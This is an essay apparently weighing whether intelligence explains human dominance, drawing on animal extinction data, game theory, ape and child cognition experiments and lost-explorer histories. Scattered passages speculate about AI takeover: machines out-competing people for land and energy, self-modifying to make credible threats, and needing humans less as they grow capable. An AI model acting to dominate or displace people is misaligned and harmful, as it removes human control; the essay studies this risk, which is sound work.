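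Large brains seem to have been more helpful in the past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 that are still alive. The survivors had brains 53% larger than extinct species of similar size after allowing for differences between the main groups of mammals, and 14% larger after a stricter correction for ancestry. For example, elephants survived, while the American mastodon, which had a relatively small brain, died out. UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* reports that most carnivores with larger brains were less likely to go extinct over the past 40 million years. The biologist Eric Abelson, who did that research, thinks humans have since changed what it takes to survive.

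This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because humans probably caused many of the extinctions in Dembitzer's sample too. Perhaps a clever animal could learn to avoid people with spears but can't do much about guns and logging roads. The earlier extinctions may also have removed most of the small-brained large mammals, which would leave a biased sample of species alive today.

Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, even when it is measured accurately. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, found that measurements for the same bird species vary substantially between datasets, which makes conclusions drawn from them less secure. The mammal data may be better. Among 407 species with several independent measurements, Sol's group found that 93% of the variation in relative brain size was between species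 rather than within them.

With those reservations, the evidence mostly supports the sample-of-one objection. Below the human level, intelligence looks like one useful trait among several. It helps some animals survive in unfamiliar places, but it comes with slow reproduction, which can lead to extinction. Even the successful introductions fall far short of dominance, since the newcomers only have to persist to count as a success.

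### Ants

Ants have done very well with roughly a quarter of a million brain cells each, compared with about 86 billion in a human. They live on every continent except Antarctica, and by recent estimates they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food, and other species herd aphids and drink the sugary liquid the aphids produce. No individual ant understands farming, but a colony can farm because each ant follows fairly simple rules.

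So large-scale cooperation can bring ecological success without much individual intelligence. It hasn't given ants power over large animals, though, and their methods change slowly, mainly by evolution. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests that ants with bigger brains might have won. If that is right, cooperation and intelligence are much more powerful together than apart. The combination is worrying in machines, because copies of a single program might cooperate as closely as ants do while being more intelligent.

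### A threshold

If more intelligence usually brings only a modest advantage, the much larger advantage it brought humans needs explaining. The opening post suggests that a qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals. On this view, an animal slightly smarter than its rivals gains little until it crosses the divide, and then it gains enormously.

Participants in the discussion disagree about what the divide is. Several think it is cumulative culture, which is probably the best candidate. Another thinks it is the ability to make weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws, and that the bow and arrow was enough. A third thinks it is shelter and food storage, which then led to weapons. These suggestions are hard to test against one another because only one surviving lineage has crossed the divide, and it acquired all of them.

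If human dominance came from crossing a threshold, that would explain why chimpanzees don't dominate leopards despite being more intelligent. But it would also mean that a machine that is merely more intelligent than people might not dominate them. One participant goes further and argues that machines can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and humans already do. On this view, the only remaining difference is speed.

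Differences in amount can matter a great deal even among those who have crossed the threshold. On any of these accounts, humans crossed it long before they had industry, and industry still greatly increased their power over gorillas. Another participant imagines waking for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to be overwhelmed by the changes within a few waking days. A society of fast machines could put people in that position even if the machines had no new kind of thinking.

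There may still be a second threshold. Candidates raised in the discussion include the ability to copy oneself, avoid death, rewrite one's own code, and be expert in every field at once. Machines would have some of these abilities, but that doesn't show that any of them would be decisive. The post's writer considers the question open and has seen no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that a second threshold exists.

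Better evidence would come from what happens as machines improve. A chimpanzee can't use a rifle or learn to make one from a human's instructions, whereas people can often use a discovery they couldn't have made. If people can keep understanding and using what machines discover, people and machines will share much of the benefit, and the gap in power will grow more slowly than the gap in ability. It would suggest a second threshold if machines built on one another's discoveries in ways that people couldn't follow even with help, or if small improvements in machines suddenly produced large gains in contests with well-equipped human teams. Steady gains that people could copy would be evidence against one. None of these tests is conclusive, since there may be no warning before machines cross a threshold.

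### When unequal rivals coexist

Writers on AI risk often illustrate the power of intelligence with games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A participant in the LessWrong discussion objects that most real conflicts aren't like this, because a fight can leave both sides worse off. He points to the *Hawk-Dove game*, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals competing for food or mates often stop short of serious fighting.

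Suppose two animals want food worth 20 points, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −50 points. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of wanting the food but retreats if the other attacks, and two Doves share the food. Two equally strong Hawks each win half the time, so on average each gets 10 points of food and loses 25 to injury. The table shows how many points an animal can expect to get.

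| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −15 | 20 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 10 |

If a share *h* of the population are Hawks, a Hawk gets −15*h* + 20(1 − *h*) on average and a Dove gets 10(1 − *h*). These are equal when *h* is 0.4. Above that share, Doves do better and become more common, and below it Hawks do, so the population settles at 40% Hawks and 60% Doves. In general, the share of Hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as the loss is greater than the value of the prize.

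This version explains why fighters and non-fighters coexist, but it assumes equal strength, so it doesn't explain why the strong leave the weak alone. The model can include unequal strength by giving one animal a probability *q* of winning a fight. Fighting a determined opponent is then worth 20*q* − 50(1 − *q*) to that animal, and backing down is worth nothing. It gains by fighting only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. With a 60% chance of winning, it would lose 8 points on average, and with a 90% chance it would gain 13.

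Below 71%, a weaker rival can get its way by convincing the stronger one that it will fight regardless. The same thing happens in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly can't swerve, a rational opponent will, however clever. But a clever opponent can make commitments too, and a machine that could change its own program and prove it had done so might be better at this than people are.

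When the stronger animal's chance of winning is above 71%, the threat stops working, because the stronger animal does better by fighting even if the weaker one never gives in. The weaker side can raise that threshold by making a fight more harmful to the stronger one. If injury meant losing 500 points instead of 50, the stronger animal would need a 96% chance of winning. Gorillas can't do this to the logging industry. People might be able to do it to machines, as long as the machines depended on power stations and factories that people could damage.

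An animal that avoids every fight can still starve, because a Dove that meets only Hawks never gets any food.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Many unequal species get along without either having to threaten the other. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among them, although the wolves could easily take their young. The wolves mostly leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which seem to be easier to catch near the monkeys. *Mutualism*, a relationship that benefits both sides, can survive a huge difference in power, as it does between humans and the honeybees that pollinate crops.

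Mutualism requires the weaker side to provide something the stronger side can't get more easily elsewhere. Horses met this condition for thousands of years, until engines replaced most of them. A machine might need people to run mines and power stations at first, but it would find it easier to do without them as it became more capable. Butler's hope that machines would look after people because they needed them is therefore weakest for the most capable machines, which people have most reason to fear. Mutualism also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since chickens are useful to people and most of them live badly.

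Animals that can hurt each other may also avoid each other. Swimmers, for example, generally find it easier to move than to kill every jellyfish in the bay. This works when leaving is easier than fighting and there is somewhere else to go. A machine that could get its energy in uninhabited places might leave people alone for the same reason. Avoidance works less well if the stronger side keeps expanding. Cross River gorillas, for example, can keep to the hills only as long as people don't want that land.

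Indifference is the most common relationship between species, since most never affect each other much. People ignore most plankton, usually without harming them. But indifference is safe for the weaker side only if the stronger side's activities don't use up or ruin what it needs, as logging ruins gorillas' habitat.

To predict how machines would treat people, we should look at how humans have treated species whose needs overlap with ours. Large land mammals, which need space and are worth eating, have done much worse than plankton. People would be in a similar position to those mammals if machines wanted the same land and energy as people. Most of the species that humans leave alone live where people don't, or need things people don't want, so we can't conclude from their number that machines would probably leave people alone too.

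### Hinton's question

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, asked in a BBC radio interview that December how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The only one he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, and he said it took a lot of evolution to make that possible. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct.

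A baby has a good deal of influence over its mother. It can wake her, make her feed it and keep her close. Its crying works because she already cares what happens to it, not because it outwits her, and she cares because mothers who looked after their babies left more descendants. The baby doesn't dominate her in the sense used here, since she decides where they live and what they do, and it depends on her for survival much more than she depends on it. The example gives people a reason to build machines that care about them, but little hope of controlling machines that don't.

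Some parasites can change the behaviour of more intelligent animals. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces sexually only in cats. Infected rats lose some of their fear of the smell of cats, which probably makes them easier to catch. Some fungi make an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto it before it dies, which puts the fungus in a good position to spread its spores. These parasites have no brains, but the host's greater intelligence doesn't protect it because they have evolved ways of interfering with its body from the inside.

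People have similar access to machines, because they choose the training and can change the internal settings. But parasites evolved their methods of control over a vast number of generations, and most attempts presumably failed. Their control is also narrow. *Toxoplasma* can make a rat less afraid of cats but can't give it a new purpose. People would need much broader control over a machine, and they might not get many attempts.

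Hinton's question also leaves out how often any species controls another, and the answer isn't informative without that comparison. Less intelligent species rarely control more intelligent ones, but outside the human case, species rarely control each other at all. Chimpanzees and leopards, for example, don't control each other. When another organism does control an animal's behaviour, it is often a parasite much simpler than its host.

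## Children and apes given the same tests

Greater intelligence gives most animals only a modest advantage, which raises the question of what the human brain can do that an ape's can't. The human brain is about three times as large. According to the *general intelligence hypothesis*, the extra tissue makes people better at every kind of thinking, so they remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, humans evolved mainly to be better at communicating and learning from one another, and children then pick up most other human skills from the people around them.

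The two hypotheses make different predictions about children too young for school. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, children should be well ahead on social tasks but roughly level with apes on tasks involving objects.

### A battery of 16 tasks

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Each subject did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a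 solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The last two test *theory of mind*, which means understanding what others see, want or know.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
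| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because on some tasks guessing would give the right answer a third or half of the time. But the pattern across species is what the cultural hypothesis predicts, and Herrmann's group concluded that the results gave no support to the general intelligence hypothesis.

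Describing children as equal to chimpanzees at physical tasks and far ahead at social ones overstates the contrast. A quarter of the causality score comes from each subject's single try at using a stick to pull in a reward, at which 74% of the chimpanzees but only 23% of the children succeeded. On the other three causality tasks, such as telling from a noise where the food is, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Much of the social gap also comes from one task, the three trials of social learning. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

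Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's lead on causality and offered another explanation for it. They suggested that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts.

Age is a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children were two and a half and had most of their growing still to do. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at dealing with space, number and cause. According to the cultural hypothesis, this advantage comes from language, schooling and practice, but children's brains also mature over the same years, so testing them at two and a half can't show how much each contributes.

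It is also unclear how sensitive the battery is to general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but their results were largely comparable. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for birds. Either apes gain little from their larger brains or the tasks miss much of what they gain. If the tasks can't distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

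### Copying needless steps

The social learning task produced the largest gap in the battery, and other experiments have looked more closely at how children and apes copy. In *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Nagell and colleagues (1993) gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rake and put something they wanted out of reach. Some watched a person use the rake one way, and others watched a person use it another way. The children used whichever method they had seen. The chimpanzees behaved the same whichever demonstration they had watched, but did better than chimpanzees who had watched none. They seem to have learned that the rake could bring the object closer and then worked out their own way of using it. Psychologists call this *emulation*, copying the result, as opposed to *imitation*, copying the actions.

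Chimpanzees can imitate, though, as Horner and Whiten (2005) showed in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. Twelve young chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda watched a person get food out of a box. The person hit a bolt on top of the box, removed it and poked a stick into the hole underneath, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull the food out. The actions on top achieved nothing, because a barrier inside kept the stick away from the food. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied both the useless and the useful actions. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hit the barrier, they left out the useless ones. Children aged three and four copied the useless actions with both boxes.

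The chimpanzees were in a sense cleverer here, but the children's habit has a large advantage when a learner can't tell which steps matter, as a beginner usually can't. It raises *transmission fidelity*, the probability that a skill is copied correctly from one individual to the next. Suppose a technique has ten necessary steps. A learner who gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting all ten right. If the learner gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. A species that drops steps whose purpose it can't see will tend to lose its most complicated techniques first.

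A species also has to adopt improvements, and chimpanzees are slow to do so. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way of getting a reward from a puzzle box and then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while their own method still worked. Most switched after the researchers made the old method much less efficient, so they were able to learn the new one but usually had too little reason to. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave a similar test to 167 American children aged three to five, and most switched. However, 85% of the children who switched went back to the inefficient method later, so the difference between the species is smaller than it first appears.

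### The three-stage puzzle box

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of whether a group could build on its own discoveries, using a box with three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

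The researchers gave the box to four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, for 30 hours per group. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four more reached the second. Kevin Laland, one of the researchers, said in a podcast quoted in CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* that the third-stage solution didn't seem to spread to any other chimpanzees. Training a chimpanzee to open all three stages in front of her group didn't help the others much. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children had two and a half hours per group, and 15 of the 35 reached the third stage.

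Dean and colleagues used the results to test eight explanations of why other animals don't accumulate knowledge as people do. The evidence didn't support four of them: that animals steal one another's rewards, that dominant animals hog the apparatus, that animals don't watch low-ranking inventors, and that animals stop looking once they have a method that works. The other four explanations, which concerned teaching, language, imitation and generosity, fitted the evidence well. The researchers saw 23 clear cases of teaching, all by children and all involving speech. Children spontaneously gave away stickers 215 times, whereas no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave food to another. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied what they saw others do.

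The children may not have needed this help. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine reached the third stage, fewer than the 15 in Dean's groups, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Being in a group seems mainly to have affected whether children got started. Nineteen of the children working alone never completed the first stage, compared with eight in the groups. Of those who did complete it, 56% went on to reach the third stage in both studies (9 of 16 alone and 15 of 27 in groups).

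About a quarter of the children who worked alone solved a box that only one of 33 chimpanzees solved, although the chimpanzees had far longer and could watch one another. So by the age of four, some of the human advantage is in individual children, not just in how they interact. This doesn't show that the advantage is innate, because four-year-olds have had years of practice with buttons and doors and plenty of help from adults. The experimenter also encouraged the children to keep trying and told them that better stickers were available, which nobody could explain to the chimpanzees.

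Whether the box tests cumulative culture depends on the definition. Some researchers require only that a group's methods improve as its members learn from one another. Others require a result that no individual could have invented alone. This report uses the second definition, under which the box does not test cumulative culture.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Dean's group treats teaching and imitation as abilities that make cumulative culture possible. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* considers whether teaching is instead partly a consequence of cumulative culture. Once a group has skills that are hard to pick up by watching, parents who teach those skills have a bigger advantage over parents who don't.

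### Whether the tests are fair to apes

The children in these studies had grown up among people, and people designed and ran the tests. In Herrmann's study, a parent sat with each child, while some of the apes faced the experimenter through a mesh panel. Many of the chimpanzees at Ngamba Island were there because hunters had killed their mothers for meat. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues in *What Makes Us Human?* (2007) that differences like these in upbringing and testing could produce many of the results that psychologists attribute to species. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins make the same argument in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019).

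Herrmann and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference when the other participant was a human rather than an ape. The apes also approached new people and objects more readily than the children did, and an ape's boldness didn't predict its score on the social tasks. So nervousness probably doesn't explain the gap.

The effect of upbringing is harder to dismiss. In 1993, Michael Tomasello, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger compared two-year-old children with two groups of chimpanzees, one raised by their mothers and the other by people who talked to them and shared activities with them. The chimpanzees raised by people imitated new actions about as well as the children did, and better than the children after a delay. Those raised by their mothers did much worse. If a human upbringing can make an ape imitate like a child, some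 of the difference between ordinary apes and ordinary children must come from upbringing.

But upbringing doesn't explain the whole difference between apes and children. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. At first Gua did better than Donald on many tests, and she learned to respond to spoken phrases, but she never spoke. Donald began to imitate her food bark. One pair proves little, but apes in later attempts to teach them language also learned far less than children learn without lessons.

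Dogs raise another doubt about the social tasks. They have been bred to live with humans, and they do better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this kind but worse on physical ones. Dogs have no cumulative culture, so following a human's pointing finger can't be what makes such culture possible. Social learning, which the battery also tests, is a much more plausible candidate.

Some critics also object to the rewards in Dean's experiment. Victoria Horner, who ran the experiment with the transparent box, asked in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* whether the children would have been so relaxed if they had been working for sweets. She thinks chimpanzees have the elements of cumulative culture but take longer to invent behaviours and need to see them more often to learn them.

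### Where chimpanzees match or beat people

Chimpanzees have beaten people on at least one test of memory. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals at scattered positions on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 80% of the time even when the numerals appeared for 0.21 seconds. University students did about as well when they had 0.65 seconds, but fell to around 40% at 0.21 seconds.

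Ayumu, however, had practised for years, unlike the students. When Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) gave two people extensive practice at the task, their accuracy came to match Ayumu's. So the original result doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people, but it is still impressive that a chimpanzee can reach a level that people need training to match.

Practice probably also helps explain a newer result. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* describes four chimpanzees that touched four numerals in ascending order faster than people new to the task. Ayumu and another chimpanzee took about 0.7 seconds to respond, whether the numerals had one digit or two. The humans took about a second with one-digit numerals and 1.5 seconds with two-digit ones.

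Success in competitive games depends on anticipating a rival. Suppose two players each press left or right without seeing what the other does. The Matcher gets four pieces of apple if both press left and one piece if both press right. The Mismatcher gets two pieces whenever they press different sides. If the Mismatcher presses left with probability *p*, the Matcher can expect 4*p* pieces from pressing left and 1 − *p* from pressing right. The Mismatcher should make these amounts equal, which means pressing left only a fifth of the time. If it pressed left more often, the Matcher could exploit this by always pressing left. The Matcher should press each side half the time, since a mismatch earns the Mismatcher two pieces whichever side it presses. At these rates neither player can gain by changing, which game theorists call an *equilibrium*.

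Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, had chimpanzees play three competitive games. The chimpanzees' choices were extremely close to the equilibrium rates and shifted when the rewards changed, as game theory predicts. Two groups of people playing under similar conditions were further from equilibrium than the chimpanzees and responded less to what had happened in earlier rounds.

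This result counts against the idea that people are better than chimpanzees at everything that matters in a conflict. If species competed in short one-on-one games with equal equipment, chimpanzees might do about as well as people. The chimpanzees may not have reasoned about their opponents' plans, though, since an animal can end up near equilibrium just by adjusting to its recent wins and losses.

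### Rival accounts of the human difference

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli think the crucial difference is in reasoning. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), they argue that animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a key is to a lock as a tin opener is to a tin, because the key and the tin opener have the same role even though they don't look alike. People use the same ability to think about forces, beliefs and debts, which they can't see. This fits Herrmann's suggestion about hidden causes, and it would explain why the children succeeded at using a noise to infer where food was. Sarah, a chimpanzee trained to use symbols, seemed to solve analogies like the one about the key, but Penn and his co-authors think she could have used simpler strategies.

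Tomasello attributes the difference to cooperation. He argues that apes understand what others want, but humans also form *shared intentions*, in which each partner treats a goal as "ours" and knows that the other does too. In an experiment by Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006), an adult stopped partway through a joint game. Children under two tried to get the adult to start again, but young chimpanzees never did. Shared goals would make teaching worthwhile, because the teacher would care whether the learner succeeds.

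Evidence that apes understand a good deal about what others see and want has made this account more precise. The Los Angeles Times article *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps* noted that the issue of *Science* with Herrmann's results also carried a study showing that apes and monkeys read others' intentions well. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees also look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object is hidden, and direct information to group members who lack it. They can be generous when it benefits them. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) found that chimpanzees raised their offers over time when they had to compete with another chimpanzee to have an offer accepted. If Tomasello is right, apes lack the motive to share a goal or the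 ability to keep one in common.

Language is an obvious candidate too. It lets people describe things that aren't present, correct a learner's mistake and pass on a method without demonstrating it. It may also change how people think. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had developed a new sign language as children. The first generation had few signs for mental states and did worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. They improved after they learned more of those signs. But language can't be the whole explanation. Every child has to learn one, so human infants must have some advantage over apes in learning before they have language.

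Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that children learn imitation, theory of mind and language from other people, much as they learn to read. Reading changes the brain and feels effortless to an adult, but writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a special ability for it. She thinks humans inherit a modest genetic starter kit that includes more tolerance of others, more attention to faces and voices, and a greater capacity for general learning and memory. Her account fits well with the fact that apes raised among humans imitate, but it has more trouble explaining why those apes don't acquire the other abilities.

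These accounts overlap, and no experiment has yet separated them cleanly. But they have different implications for the premise that superior cognition explains human dominance, because Penn and his co-authors place the crucial ability in individuals and Tomasello places it in cooperation. If Heyes is right, a newcomer with a strong enough capacity to learn might pick up the rest from human culture.

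My best guess from these experiments is that humans are moderately better than apes at individual learning and reasoning, and also have a strong tendency to copy and teach. The children who opened Dean's box alone are evidence of better individual learning and reasoning. The exact copying of useless steps is evidence of the social tendency, because extra cleverness would not lead a child to do it.

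### Recent evidence on culture and reasoning in animals

Two experiments published in March 2024 suggest that some animals can learn from others what they couldn't have worked out for themselves, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. In one, reported in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and shut the drawer. None of the 66 managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the method.

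Alice Bridges and colleagues found the same thing in an animal with a tiny brain. In *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone* (2024), bees had to push a blue tab out of the way before pushing a red one to reach sugar water. Untrained colonies never solved this, even with access to the task over as many as 24 days. The researchers could teach it to a bee only by giving an extra reward after the first step. About a third of the bees that foraged with a trained bee learned both steps without the extra reward.

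These results show only that the animals tested didn't invent the solution in the time they had. A larger sample might include a genius that would. The same limit applies to claims about what no human could invent alone, so the comparison is fair.

Boesch has argued from more than 30 years of fieldwork that wild chimpanzees' more complex techniques, such as nut-cracking and getting honey from underground nests, grew out of simpler ones. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have inferred this history rather than observed it. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists similar claims about crows, pigeons, baboons, macaques, bighorn sheep and moose, all of them disputed. Some kinds of accumulation may need little special ability. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*,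 each baboon tried to reproduce a pattern of squares, and its attempt became the pattern for the next baboon. The patterns became more regular and easier to copy as they passed along the chain, simply because irregular ones didn't survive copying.

Apes also reason better than many philosophers have supposed. *Chimps can do something that AI can't* (Flam, 2025) describes an experiment at Ngamba Island in which chimpanzees chose between two canisters that might contain food. They might see food through a window or hear it rattle, and the researchers then added, removed or changed evidence and let them choose again. In one test, what had looked like fruit turned out to be a picture, and the chimpanzees disregarded it and relied on a weaker clue they remembered from earlier. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Flam that this requires *metacognition*, the ability to assess what one knows and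 doesn't know. A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzees had learned which kinds of clue to trust, but even that is more than learning that one canister usually has food. The result is some evidence against the view that only humans can evaluate their own reasons.

If bees can learn what they can't invent and chimpanzees can weigh evidence, something else must set humans apart. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman propose an answer in *Human Culture Is Uniquely Open-Ended Rather Than Uniquely Cumulative* (2024). They accept that other animals accumulate inherited advantages. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, takes a piece of her colony's fungus with her when she founds a new colony, and the crop has changed over millions of years of being passed on this way. But in other species such accumulation eventually stops, while people keep finding new kinds of things to improve. Morgan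 and Feldman attribute this to people's ability to plan long sequences of actions in which one task contains many smaller ones.

Morgan and Feldman's view would change where the threshold between humans and other animals lies. They hold that many species accumulate some knowledge, and that the threshold depends on whether this accumulation eventually stops. As Reindl and colleagues recognised, that is hard to test with a puzzle box. Dean's box has only three stages, so a group of children who mastered it had nothing left to discover.

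## Lost explorers and Tasmania: ingenuity against inherited knowledge

Every adult has grown up with some inherited knowledge, so no experiment can show how far a normal adult brain would get without any. The closest thing to a test is what happens to adults stranded where the knowledge they grew up with is of little use. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) call this "the lost European explorer experiment" in *The cultural niche*. Explorers get stuck in a place where local people live well, and they die or suffer terribly unless those people help them.

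### The Franklin expedition

Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain in 1845 with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the top of North America. The ships carried a large library and enough food for three years. In 1846 the sea froze around them near King William Island. When food ran short, the crews abandoned the ships and tried to walk out. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years. The Netsilik Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

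The Netsilik and their neighbours had extensive knowledge that was hard to guess. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found one of its breathing holes under the snow, smelled it to check it was still in use, and probed the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan his thrust. He then covered most of the hole, tethered a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He could stand still that long because he wore caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and several layers of stockings and boots. Killing caribou took a powerful bow, which is hard to make without good wood, so the Inuit lashed a web of sinew to the back of a short bow made of driftwood, horn or antler. With no trees to burn, they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat.

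Many of these techniques depend on one another. A sailor who worked out how to hunt seals but not how to dress for the cold would have frozen while waiting at the breathing hole. Someone learning by trial and error would have needed to get several techniques right at about the same time.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to drive dog sleds, catch seals and make clothes from animal skins. His whole crew survived both winters, and the expedition later completed the first voyage through the passage.

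Several facts complicate Boyd and colleagues' conclusion that the British had the same intelligence as the Inuit and two years in which to use it. Amundsen's crew numbered seven, whereas 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they left the ships, and it is doubtful that the land could have fed so many people in one place even if they had all been skilled hunters. Franklin's crews also had food on board for most of those two years, so they had little reason to learn to live off the land until they were already weak. And they brought a great deal of their own culture, including woollen uniforms and naval discipline, some of which was unsuited to the Arctic.

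### Burke, Wills and the nardoo

Boyd and colleagues mention the Burke and Wills expedition only in passing. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes how Joseph Henrich and Richard McElreath had already used it to make the same point. Robert Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne in 1860 and crossed Australia from south to north. When they got back to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, the party waiting there had left that morning. Both men were dead by early July, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived all year.

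In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) retells how the Yandruwandha gave the explorers cakes made from the seeds of a plant called nardoo. The explorers then gathered nardoo themselves, ground it up and mixed it with water, as they had seen it done, but did not roast the seed cases first. The unroasted nardoo filled them up but deprived them of vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths.

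Nardoo is a fern, so its "seeds" are hard cases full of spores. They contain thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. A severe lack of B1 causes beriberi, which weakens the legs and the heart. John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed beriberi as the cause of death in the journal *Nature* in 1994. This fits Wills's last diary entries, in which he had a good appetite and plenty of nardoo but kept getting weaker.

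The diagnosis is still a guess, though. No doctor examined the men. They had walked to the north coast and back on short rations, and starvation and scurvy could explain much of the same weakness. Roasting may not have been the step that mattered, since some accounts of the Aboriginal method emphasize washing the flour in plenty of water more. Levy's claim that the explorers spurned help is also only half true. Burke drove away people offering him fish, but at the end of June he and John King, the third survivor, went looking for the Yandruwandha as their last hope.

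King's survival is the best evidence in the story that a person was much better off among people who knew the country. After Burke died, King found the Yandruwandha and lived with them until a rescue party arrived in September. He ate nardoo too, but he also got fish, shelter and company, so his survival doesn't show that the explorers died because they didn't know how to prepare nardoo.

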